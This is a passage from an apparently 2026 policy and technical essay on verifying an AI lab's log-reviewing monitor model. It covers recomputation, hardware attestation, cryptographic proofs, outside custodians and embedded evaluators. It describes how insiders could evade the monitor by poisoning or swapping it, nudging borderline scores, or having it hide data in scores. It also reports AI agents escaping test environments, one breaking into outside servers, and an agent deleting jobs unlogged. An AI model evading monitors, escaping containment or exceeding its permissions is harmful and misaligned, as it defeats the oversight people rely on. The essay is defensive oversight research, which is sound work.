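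*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) did this by measuring how much higher the trusted copy scored its own token than the recorded one. With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched. The method needed 300 tokens to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, and it required no extra work from the company running the model. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and the method missed some of them when the checker had to allow for different types of chip. It worked much better when both sides used the same chips and software, which a lab could easily arrange for an overnight review.

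Log review is also easier to check because one token, the score, matters most. If the recorded score is 5 and the trusted copy produces an 8, rounding is an unlikely explanation. An insider could still change borderline 7s to 6s, just below Tarn's alert threshold. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the seed and altered only near-ties could sometimes go undetected for 250 replies. Tarn could catch most of these changes by having an analyst read every session whose two scores fall on different sides of the threshold.

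Repeating a review takes about as much computation as the original, since most of the work is reading the log. Rechecking every review would roughly double the reviewer's computing bill.

The harder problem is who does the checking. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the verification server is honest, that the log is append-only, and that nobody can predict or influence the sample. These assumptions are reasonable when the threat is a hacked server. At Tarn, however, the head of security would probably control the server, the log and the sampling, so an outside party would need to run the verification server or closely supervise it, and would need access to the weights.

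### How many reviews to check

Suppose a checker recomputes a random share *f* of reviews, and an insider has swapped *k* of them for reviews by a more lenient model. Each swapped review escapes the check with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of noticing at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

This assumes that recomputing a swapped review always exposes it.

| Share recomputed | 1 review swapped | 5 swapped | 100 swapped |
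|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A 1% sample works well against a company that secretly uses a cheaper model to save money, because the company has to swap many replies. An insider hiding their own misconduct may need to swap only five reviews. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those swaps, the checker would have to recompute 45% of all reviews.

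Replacing the reviewer altogether might not make detection easier. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained to be secretly loyal behaved almost exactly like the originals in ordinary conversations. A similar model could read all 20,000 of Tarn's daily logs and score only five differently from the original, so *k* would still be about five for a checker who compares replies.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a second method that may help. The server saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal activity, which can differ even when the words are the same. The method detected 4-bit compression from two tokens, but the researchers didn't test it on a model retrained to favour someone. It can't replace comparing the replies, because someone could write a false review, run the correct model over it and record a valid fingerprint.

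Catching rare, targeted swaps therefore requires checking every review. If that is too expensive, the lab could start with reviews of sessions run by the people best placed to interfere. Five executives who each run 20 sessions a day produce 100 reviews a day, and rechecking all of them would add 0.5% to Tarn's reviewing costs. But this would miss an executive who uses a junior employee's account.

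When the lab does rely on sampling, it should commit to its records before the sample is chosen. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) examines a system in which the audited party's own records determine the sample. A cheater can keep altering the records until the sample happens to miss the false ones. In a test on a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. To prevent this, the lab should send its root to the witnesses before an outsider supplies the random numbers that select the sample. The outsider should also treat a missing answer as a failed check, because otherwise the lab could refuse to answer whenever the sample included false records.

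### Alternatives to running it twice

Hardware attestation relies on chips that can run software in a sealed environment, which even the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the software starts, the chip signs a hash of it with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. If that software runs only when the weights and instructions match the committed hashes, the chip's signature can show which model and instructions produced every review.

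Attestation is commercially available and has fairly low performance overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that confidential computing reduced throughput by 1% to 3% on well-configured systems and by 30% to 40% on standard software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested an older chip, on which two models produced 17.7% and 21.1% more text per second with the protection off. Neither study tested whether the protection withstands an attack.

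Attestation also shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer, as Song points out, and ties the scheme to particular chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its links to other H100s, though the next generation encrypts both. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Nvidia also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the H100's guarantee. This matters when the lab owns the building that houses the chips, because a chief executive might be able to arrange for someone to tamper with one, even though a junior engineer probably couldn't.

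Statistical tests need no special hardware and little cooperation from the company under test. The tester sends many requests and checks whether the replies have the pattern expected of the named model. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that a few hundred requests, costing a few cents, were enough to detect a provider that used another model for 10% of its replies. But five swaps in 20,000 reviews is a rate of 0.025%, 400 times lower. The tester also needs a reliable reference for comparison. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), for example, uses a trusted service running the same model, which may not exist for a lab's unreleased model.

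Cryptographic proof gives the strongest guarantee. It lets anyone check that the committed weights produced a particular reply, without having the weights or trusting the chip. Generating these proofs has also become much faster. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. A year later, in *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one chip.

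Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens. Tarn's 600 million words a day are about 800 million tokens, so proving all the reviews would cost about $12,500 a day at that rate. Proofs for a frontier model would cost far more. The proofs also leak information, and Tarn would produce enough of them in a day (about 20,000) to reveal a secret model's weights.

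FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, keeps the weights hidden and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. *Maverick* (2026) reports that proving one token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds on an H100, plus about 21 seconds to verify the proof. By default each proof covers a single token, which could suit a review that starts with its score. But a 30,000-word session is about 40 times as long as the prompt Anthropic tested.

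Both systems prove that an output came from a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and this version can behave differently from the original. Solberg's version had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A lab could deal with this by using the whole-number version as its reviewer and running all its tests on that version.

Proofs that take less work to produce check less of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that takes 12 milliseconds to verify and very little time to produce, whereas a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds to produce. Lim and Yong ran a 70-billion-parameter model for about 14 hours and proved five of the computation's 163 parts, which gave them less than a 2% chance of catching a single false part. Song's system works with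 the ordinary arithmetic that labs use, but at its default settings a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every reply and still pass. That isn't acceptable for log review, where changing one token can suppress an alert, though it may be acceptable to a customer who wants to know which model they paid for.

| Method | Extra cost | What the checker relies on | Catches one altered score? |
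|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | About one review per check | A trusted copy of the weights | Yes, if that review is checked |
| Hardware attestation | 1% to 3% at best, often much more | The chip and its manufacturer | Yes, unless someone breaks the protection |
| Statistical tests | Cents per test | A trusted reference for comparison | Almost certainly not |
| Full cryptographic proof | 41 to 50 times the inference in *Sable* | Mathematics and the commitment | Yes |

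For now, recomputing every review on a machine that insiders don't control looks like the best option. It takes far less compute than full proofs and doesn't depend on the lab's own hardware being secure against tampering by the lab. Attestation would be a sensible addition.

### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic aimed to prototype "provable inference", a way to sign outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights, by 30 September 2026. On 19 October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported that the prototype ran on production inference, the systems that handle real work, and checked that outputs came from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company had started signing all its internal token traffic, and this had already revealed one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch".

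Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification". It aims to provide high assurance that nobody has tampered with the stream of tokens. Anthropic says there are several ways to do this and that the old name suggested too narrow an approach.

Catching a very rare fault is a good sign that the signing works on real traffic, but it is little evidence that the signing would catch deliberate tampering by someone who knows the system. The update doesn't specify which method the prototype uses, what share of outputs it checks or how often it makes mistakes. Anthropic runs the checks itself and doesn't mention any outside witnesses, so outsiders have to take its word for the results, much as they would for which model did the review.

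Anthropic's stated purpose was also different. It was worried about very sophisticated attackers who break in and modify a model after training, but the same tools would help against an insider who later swaps the reviewing model.

Verification proves that the model is the one the lab committed to, but not that the model was sound when the lab committed to it. If Tarn's engineer had already trained the reviewer to be lenient towards the chief executive, every lenient review would pass every check. A prompt that wrongly puts "executive strategy work" out of scope would also pass if the lab had committed to it.

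Publishing a hash of the reviewer's weights makes other safeguards more useful. If auditors test the weights that match a hash, their findings apply to every review that verifiably came from those weights. A lab that retrains its reviewer has to publish a new hash, so outsiders can see that the weights changed and ask why.

### Sessions that never reach the reviewer

Even a perfect reviewer can't flag a session that nobody recorded. An agent at Anthropic deleted many jobs for an employee whose AI use the company didn't log, so a reviewer would have had nothing to read, and verifying the reviewer's weights wouldn't have helped. To find such gaps, a lab has to compare its logs with records from another source.

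Sequence numbers are the easiest way to check for missing sessions. Suppose Tarn's gateway, the software that passes requests to the model, gives every session the next number as soon as it starts. If someone later deletes session 14,203, the log jumps from 14,202 to 14,204. The number has to reach the witnesses before anyone has time to delete the session and renumber the rest. The witnesses can also check that each number has a matching review, and that the log the reviewer read has the same hash as the log the gateway recorded. Otherwise, someone could cut the incriminating part before the review. Sequence numbers can't reveal a session that bypasses the gateway, because it never gets a number.

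Access records can reveal some sessions that are missing from the usage log. They show which accounts and machines connected to the model's servers, and who opened or copied the weights. If the chief executive's laptop connected 12 times on Tuesday and the usage log contains only nine sessions, the other three connections need explaining. This comparison is only useful if the people who keep the access records can't also edit the usage logs.

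Measurements of computing use are harder to evade, because a model can't run without using a chip. Suppose the meters on Tarn's servers show that its staff's sessions used 816 million tokens in a day, while the logs contain 800 million. The missing 2% might be crashed jobs and retries, or 400 hidden sessions of 40,000 tokens each. An executive who hid 20 sessions a day would add only 0.1% to the total. Totals can expose large-scale unlogged use, but not a few sessions hidden by one careful person. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay about verifying international AI agreements, also expresses doubt that aggregate figures are enough to rule out covert development.

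A lab could instead match individual runs of the model to individual log entries. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a paper from the AI risk nonprofit MIRI, proposes network taps that copy the data passing between machines. The taps commit to their records before anyone evaluates them, and checkers then recompute a random sample. The captured data can identify each run of the model, so at Tarn, a run with no matching session would stand out even if the daily totals looked normal.

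*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes something similar for all the data that enters or leaves a computing cluster, but does not cover undeclared computers. If someone copied the model to a machine outside the monitored cluster, the taps and meters would not record its use there. The record of who copied the weights might then be the only evidence, so outside witnesses should receive its root too.

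Rinberg and colleagues include a rule that no output may leave the data centre unless it matches a logged input, which could prevent many unlogged sessions. At Tarn, an executive whose session wasn't logged would get no reply. Exempting the executive would mean changing the gateway's software, which the lab can hash and commit to in the same way as the reviewer's instructions. An executive could still ask another company's chatbot from a personal phone, but that chatbot wouldn't normally have access to Tarn's code, weights or training systems.

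## Reviewer models held outside the lab

Verification can prove which model read the logs, but the lab still trains that model and decides when to replace it. If a party outside the lab kept and ran a copy of the reviewer model, the people under review would at least no longer decide when to replace it.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026), who runs Microsoft, makes a similar argument about companies that buy AI. He wants them to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", because they remain responsible for what a provider's models do, whatever the provider assures them. On that principle, Tarn could still supply the reviewer as long as someone else had authority over it.

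No lab is publicly known to use a reviewer model held outside the lab to review its own staff. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a post from Apollo Research, says that even the monitors used to watch agents are "often built from the developers' own internal models". The closest precedents are labs letting outsiders run a model for science or testing.

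### Four options

The outside reviewer could be a frozen checkpoint of the lab's own model, a rival lab's model, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), or a model that a third party builds for the purpose.

| Option | Independence | Capability | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen checkpoint | Protected from later tampering only | Best at first, then ages | Puts a second copy of the weights at risk | Cheap to store, expensive to guard |
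| Rival's model | Trained by others, but the rival can change it | Close to the best | A competitor may see the logs | Price per token |
| Open-weight model | The outsider controls the weights | At least three months behind | The outsider may see the logs | Chips and staff |
| Purpose-built model | Potentially the highest | Depends on the model it starts from | The builder may want real logs for training | Very high if built from scratch |

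Forethought gives some support for using a rival's model, suggesting that several AI projects of similar ability could have their systems monitor each other. It warns that this would stop working if one project had a large lead. The leader's own audits would be unreliable too, partly because the AI systems doing them might have secret loyalties.

A rival can also change its model without the lab's consent. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) raises the same concern about governments' use of closed models, since the vendor can modify or withdraw the service at any time. If Tarn's alerts about executives halved in the month a rival updated its model, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the update or a change in the executives' behavior.

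Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once an outsider has a copy, and the outsider can adapt it on a machine with no internet connection. The model's developer probably has no reason to favour Tarn's chief executive. But Tarn's staff can download the same model and practise on it, rewording a request until it scores 5. Keeping the prompt secret makes their practice scores a less accurate guide to the real ones, and the outsider can make them less accurate still by training its copy further in private.

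An open-weight reviewer model would need the same isolation as any other model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its test environment.

A purpose-built reviewer would be the hardest for insiders to practise on, because they would never have a copy. Building one from scratch to the standard of the best models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, going by the training costs in *AI Security Priorities* (2026). A third party would more realistically start with an open-weight model and train it on invented cases of misconduct. *Position* (2025) proposes making labs release small "analog" versions of their frontier models for outside safety research, and a third party could start with one of those instead. But the lab would have trained the analog too,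 and a small model would probably struggle with difficult cases.

An adapted open-weight model looks like the best choice for checking executives, despite being less capable. The frozen checkpoint would follow technical work better, but it needs the most elaborate setup.

### From deposit to retirement

To deposit a checkpoint, the lab hands over the weights, the software that runs them and the reviewer's instructions, with a hash of each. The recipient then has to confirm that the file is the reviewer. *Proof of retention*, an essay about preserving old models, points out that a lab could register a file of zeros instead of the model and faithfully keep it, so a third party has to certify the original. For a log reviewer, the certifier could rerun a few hundred past reviews on the deposited copy and check whether the scores match the original ones.

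*Proof of retention* estimates that storing a model of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over 30 years with backups. Keeping the model secure is more expensive and more difficult. *AI Security Priorities* calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in very few places, and cites research suggesting that security against the most capable states could take many years. A lab could reasonably object that an institute with a small security team would become the easiest place to steal its model from.

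Labs do sometimes accept the risk of placing a leading model on a government computer when they trust the host's security. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. An OpenAI representative had arrived with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Los Alamos uses the model for research such as studying how plutonium ages, and nothing suggests that it also uses the model to oversee OpenAI. The public could already use o3, so its weights were probably less sensitive than those of an unreleased model.

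Some proposals avoid a second copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training and an oversight body holds the key needed to run it outside approved environments. An outsider could likewise hold the key to Tarn's reviewer while the encrypted file stayed at Tarn. *Proof of retention* suggests that labs regularly publish a short mathematical proof that they still have the file matching a registered fingerprint, which would let an auditor ask to rerun an old review years later. In both cases, the lab could refuse to run the reviewer.

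Source-code escrow, a common arrangement in the software business, has a similar limit. A supplier deposits its code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. The agent only has to store the code, but someone has to run a log reviewer every night.

Running the reviewer model therefore requires chips, staff and up-to-date background on the lab's projects. The custodian should control the instructions and the list of people who get alerts. Tarn would have to explain its jargon and could comment on both the instructions and the list, but it shouldn't be able to veto either.

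Insiders could use an update to get rid of a reviewer they dislike, so the custodian should decide when to switch. Suppose Tarn deposits a new checkpoint every six months. For the first month after each deposit, the old and new copies could both read the same logs, and the custodian could look at every session that only the old one flags. If those sessions mostly belong to one person, the new copy shouldn't take over until someone has explained why.

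The custodian should keep each retired copy of the reviewer so that it can be used to review a disputed log again. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues for lasting access to superseded models, which lets outsiders repeat a test and makes it harder for developers to publish only their best results. According to *Proof of retention*, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. That promise might not cover a reviewer built from an unreleased model.

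This is much more than outside evaluators usually get. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

### A copy that is already compromised

Freezing a model preserves any bias it already has. If Tarn's engineer slipped the 4,000 documents into the training data in March, a checkpoint deposited in June might have the resulting bias, though one deposited in January would not. Audits at the time of deposit may miss the bias, as they mostly did in Lamerton and Roger's experiment.

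The custodian could keep several generations of the reviewer model and have the oldest recheck a sample of the logs the newest has cleared. An insider would then need to have compromised every generation. This protects best against recent interference, but does little if the first model deposited was already biased or if each generation passed a loyalty on to the next.

### How fast a frozen reviewer ages

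An older copy of the model is less likely to be compromised but is also worse at reviewing logs. As the agents in the logs become more capable, their work gets harder to follow. The reviewer might find a training method invented after the copy was frozen suspicious, or might not understand it. Staff also have longer to learn what gets past the reviewer.

There is little evidence on how much this matters. The studies that found better models to be better judges used test questions, not logs. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to establish scaling laws for automated monitors, which would help predict how well a monitor of a given ability performs. There seem to be no published figures on how quickly a frozen log reviewer loses accuracy.

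The gap between open-weight and leading models roughly indicates how far an open-weight reviewer might lag behind a lab's own model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the scores of the best open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and found when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached them. The best overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best from a US company, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters if a US lab or government won't accept a Chinese model as the reviewer.

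If Tarn replaced a frozen checkpoint every six months, the checkpoint would be three months old on average, about the same as Kimi's lag. If Tarn replaced it once a year, the average would be six months, about the same as Ergo's. A frozen checkpoint therefore wouldn't obviously be less capable than an open model. It would probably be more capable, since Raschka counts only public models and Tarn could deposit one it hasn't released.

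General scores may also understate the open models' disadvantage in log review, because the task involves recognising hacking and following technical work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity in October. They also report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as coding and data analysis.

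Labs already tolerate somewhat outdated monitors of their own. In July 2026, Anthropic was still using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 as monitors, about a month after the newer Claude Fable 5 came out. But Anthropic could have switched at any time, while an outside custodian would have to wait for the lab to deposit a newer model.

Planted cases can show when a copy has become too old. Suppose it missed 40 of 200 cases when Tarn deposited it, and misses 60 of 200 six months later. If its true miss rate hadn't changed, a rise that large would happen by chance only about once in 100 such tests. The newer set should include methods developed since the freeze, because an old reviewer is most likely to miss those.

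### Where the reading takes place

| Arrangement | Trade secrets exposed | Weights exposed | Main way to interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs sent out | Everything in the logs | None, unless the outsider also holds a checkpoint | Leaving sessions out |
| Outside model brought in on sealed hardware | Only what the results reveal | Neither side's, if the seal holds | Tampering with the hardware or refusing to run it |
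| Only summaries released | What the summaries contain | None | Writing misleading summaries |

Sending the logs to an outside reviewer is the simplest arrangement and the one labs would resist most. A thief who got a month of Tarn's logs would see the lab's code, failed experiments and plans for its next model. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies may also inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, staff screening and on-site rooms for reading documents.

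Bringing the model to the logs exposes much less. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied test questions about biology. Both went into a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment, so Anthropic never saw the questions and the institute never saw the weights. The test took less than two hours once everything was loaded.

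The trial was smaller than a nightly review of 20,000 sessions, and the method needs more work before it can handle the largest models. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. The approval rule would also have to change for log review. In the trial, each side could approve or deny every computation, which is sensible for a joint test but at Tarn would give the chief executive a veto over their own review. The custodian should report any refusal to the board as if it were an alert.

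The enclave can limit what leaves it. If the outside model returns only a score from 0 to 10 for each session, 20,000 scores carry at most 9 kilobytes, about as much as 1,500 words of text. Even a malicious reviewer that encoded secrets in its scores could leak very little of Tarn's 600 million words a day. Written reasons for the scores could carry far more, so a cleared person could read those on site.

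A frozen checkpoint can still leak information about the model through its log-probabilities, which show how likely it considered each possible next token. Charnock and colleagues note that these can reveal details such as the model's size and architecture. Log-probabilities can be withheld from the custodian's staff, who don't need them for everyday review.

Short summaries protect trade secrets best, but whoever writes them largely controls the review. If Tarn's model summarizes a session as "routine data preparation", the outside model has nothing to object to. The outside model should write the summary from the full log, inside the enclave, and Tarn should be able to remove trade secrets only if it records what it removes.

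### Checking one compiler with another

Computer security has an older version of the problem of using a tool to check itself. A compiler turns human-readable source code into an executable, the file a computer runs. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how an attacker could alter a compiler's executable so that it planted malicious code in other programs and in new copies of itself, while the compiler's source code would look clean. Schneier (2006) recounts in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that Thompson did this to an experimental victim and could then log in with full privileges and no password. The victim never noticed, because the compiler had also altered the tool for inspecting executables to hide the malicious code.

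A lab that uses its model to help train and audit the next one could be fooled in much the same way. The answer for compilers is diverse double-compiling, which Wheeler sets out in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built with a copy of itself, it works like this:

1. Choose a second compiler from an independent source.
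2. Use it to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a new compiler that should do what the source code says, although its bits will differ from the suspect's because the two compilers translate code differently.
3. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
4. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler matches its source code, the two files should be identical, because compilers that follow the same source code produced both. A mismatch suggests that the suspect contains something its source code doesn't. The test requires a deterministic compiler, one that always gives the same output for the same input.

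Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC. The second compiler doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it has no hidden trick that affects this test. To evade the test, an attacker would have to subvert both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack.

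The comparison with AI reviewers fails at the last step. Two sound reviewers can legitimately give the same log a 6 and an 8, so a mismatch proves nothing by itself. A match is also weak evidence, since models from different companies share many errors. AI models also have no real equivalent of source code. Training data and code come closest, but people can't work out a model's behaviour by reading them. Retraining a frontier model to compare the weights would be extremely expensive and probably wouldn't produce identical weights.

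Even for compilers, passing the test only shows that the executable matches the source code, which may itself do something unwelcome. Wheeler's example is a Microsoft compiler that was found in 2016 to be quietly adding usage-reporting code to the programs it compiled. Similarly, two reviewers with the same bad instructions would agree, so their agreement would not show that the instructions were good.

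An insider still has to fool two systems, and the defender can still choose the second one late and keep the choice secret.

### What to do when the reviewers disagree

Disagreement between an inside and an outside reviewer doesn't prove tampering, so someone has to read the sessions. In the earlier example, Tarn's two reviewers each raised 100 alerts a day, and about 34 coincided. Only the outside model flagged the other 66 or so on its list, and these are the ones a biased inside model would have hidden. Reading them at 15 minutes each takes about 16.5 hours a day, which is work for two full-time people.

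Tarn could cut this reading by reviewing every disagreement about the most powerful people and a random sample of the rest. If the five executives run 100 of the 20,000 daily sessions, they should account for about one outside-only alert every three days, and reading all of those would take about 30 hours a year. Reading only the large gaps, such as an 8 from the outside model and a 3 from Tarn's own, would work less well because an insider who learned the rule could train the inside model to give a 4 instead.

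Averages can help too. The outside model might score everyone a point higher because it doesn't know Tarn's jargon, so the useful figure is the extra gap for executives:

extra gap = (outside score − inside score for executives) − (outside score − inside score for other staff)

A harmless difference that affects everyone equally cancels out. If the gap between the two scores typically varies by two points from session to session, 3,000 executive sessions in a month would be enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.04 points. This could expose a reviewer that is consistently slightly lenient towards executives, although some of the gap might come from their unusual work. It wouldn't expose an insider who lowered five scores from 8 to 5, since that would move the monthly average by only 0.005 points.

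The analysts' decisions can also show where Tarn's own reviewer is less reliable. If analysts side with the outside model in 5% of disagreements about ordinary staff but 40% of those about executives, Tarn should stop relying on its own reviewer for executives' logs, whatever the cause.

### The price of a second reading

Computing will probably cost less than the analysts' time. If a second reading costs $1 per million tokens, Tarn's 800 million tokens a day would cost $800, while a combined 16.5 hours of work by two analysts at $100 an hour would cost $1,650.

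The computing bill should also fall quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, Tarn's $800 would fall to about $62 after a year. They measured this on mathematics, science and games, and caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. The decline slows from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

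A frozen checkpoint wouldn't get the full benefit of falling prices, because much of the saving comes from switching to newer models that do the same work with less computing. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of the same work falls six times as fast as the price of computing, which implies that computing gets only about 1.5 times cheaper each year. On that basis, running the same weights would still cost roughly $520 a day after a year, before any savings from better software. An outsider who can switch models would pay much less for the same quality of review.

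Falling prices also make it practical to reread the logs later. If Tarn keeps complete logs and outside witnesses hold their hashes, an outsider could review last year's executive sessions with a model that didn't exist when the executives ran them. Nobody could have practised on that model or biased it with those sessions in mind. An executive planning misconduct today would therefore have to hide it from a model that can't yet be tested. However, the second reading would come too late to prevent harm, and Tarn would have to guard a year of very sensitive records.

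## Outside evaluators and auditors who check the reviewer

An outside custodian running a lab's reviewer would still need an independent auditor, and a lab that runs its own reviewer needs one even more. The closest existing role is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, but their job is to assess models, and none of the announced scopes appears to cover the review of staff.

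Demand for embedded evaluators grew after July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models. Another Apollo post, on evaluations for AI monitoring, says outsiders should test, among other claims, whether the monitors can be trusted.

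In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge. The team would verify that Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes. Amodei compared the team to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

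### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) therefore proposes that evaluators see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. Six METR staff are now based at Anthropic, and Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their findings. They have company equipment and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

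METR could lose Anthropic's goodwill and still fund its work, because it has other sources of money. In August 2026, it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Gyges still doubts that METR can be a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the labs socially, and has only as much authority as Anthropic allows it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Auditors would probably call this a familiarity threat. It seems less serious when evaluators count something, such as how many planted cases a reviewer caught, than when they judge whether a friend's boss had an acceptable explanation.

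The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, because the supervisor's powers come from the law, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Ending the arrangement would at least look bad. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But Anthropic could also narrow METR's access gradually, and few outsiders would notice unless METR told them.

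### What a lab can redact

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how the right to publish works in practice. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information it removed was confidential and could speed up other developers.

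METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. Even without the evidence, the report prompted concern in the field about how close labs are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

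These terms would work less well for log review, because everything in a chief executive's usage log is non-public. Suppose an evaluator at Tarn discovered that the reviewer never read the chief executive's sessions. Under the same terms, Tarn could redact whose sessions were skipped, for how long and on whose orders. The evaluator could say that it had found a serious gap and that Tarn had removed the details, but readers couldn't tell whether the skipped sessions were the chief executive's or an intern's.

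A better rule would let the lab redact the contents of the logs but not basic facts about the review, such as the number of exempt accounts and the rank of their holders, the share of senior people's sessions that the reviewer read, and how many alerts about those people were closed. None of these facts would help a competitor train a model.

An evaluator who sees the full text can also judge the redactions. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed how much the company had redacted and whether its stated reasons were good.

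### Accenture and the problem of pay

Anthropic also uses the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator. It pays Accenture for the work and says there is no settled system for funding evaluators. The two were already business partners. In December 2025, they announced a joint business group built around Claude and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use the model (Anthropic, 2025).

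Under Anthropic's own, stricter criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the lab they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fee, but part of its business now depends on selling Claude to its clients. A reasonable outsider would probably doubt that it could publish a damaging finding about Anthropic's chief executive as freely as one about a stranger. So Accenture lacks independence in appearance, regardless of how its staff would act.

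Payment by the lab doesn't in itself disqualify an evaluator. Companies listed in the US pay their own auditors, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 a committee of independent directors has had to hire the auditor, set the fee and oversee the work. A lab could adopt the same arrangement immediately. It would be better still for several labs to pay into a common fund that chose the evaluators. Labs now choose their own, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that experts see this as a threat to independence.

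An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on the lab. The research nonprofit Transluce accepts no payment for its work at OpenAI, apart from computing costs, equipment and a place to work. But it hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much access it gets, which gives Transluce a reason to be agreeable.

### OpenAI's four agreements

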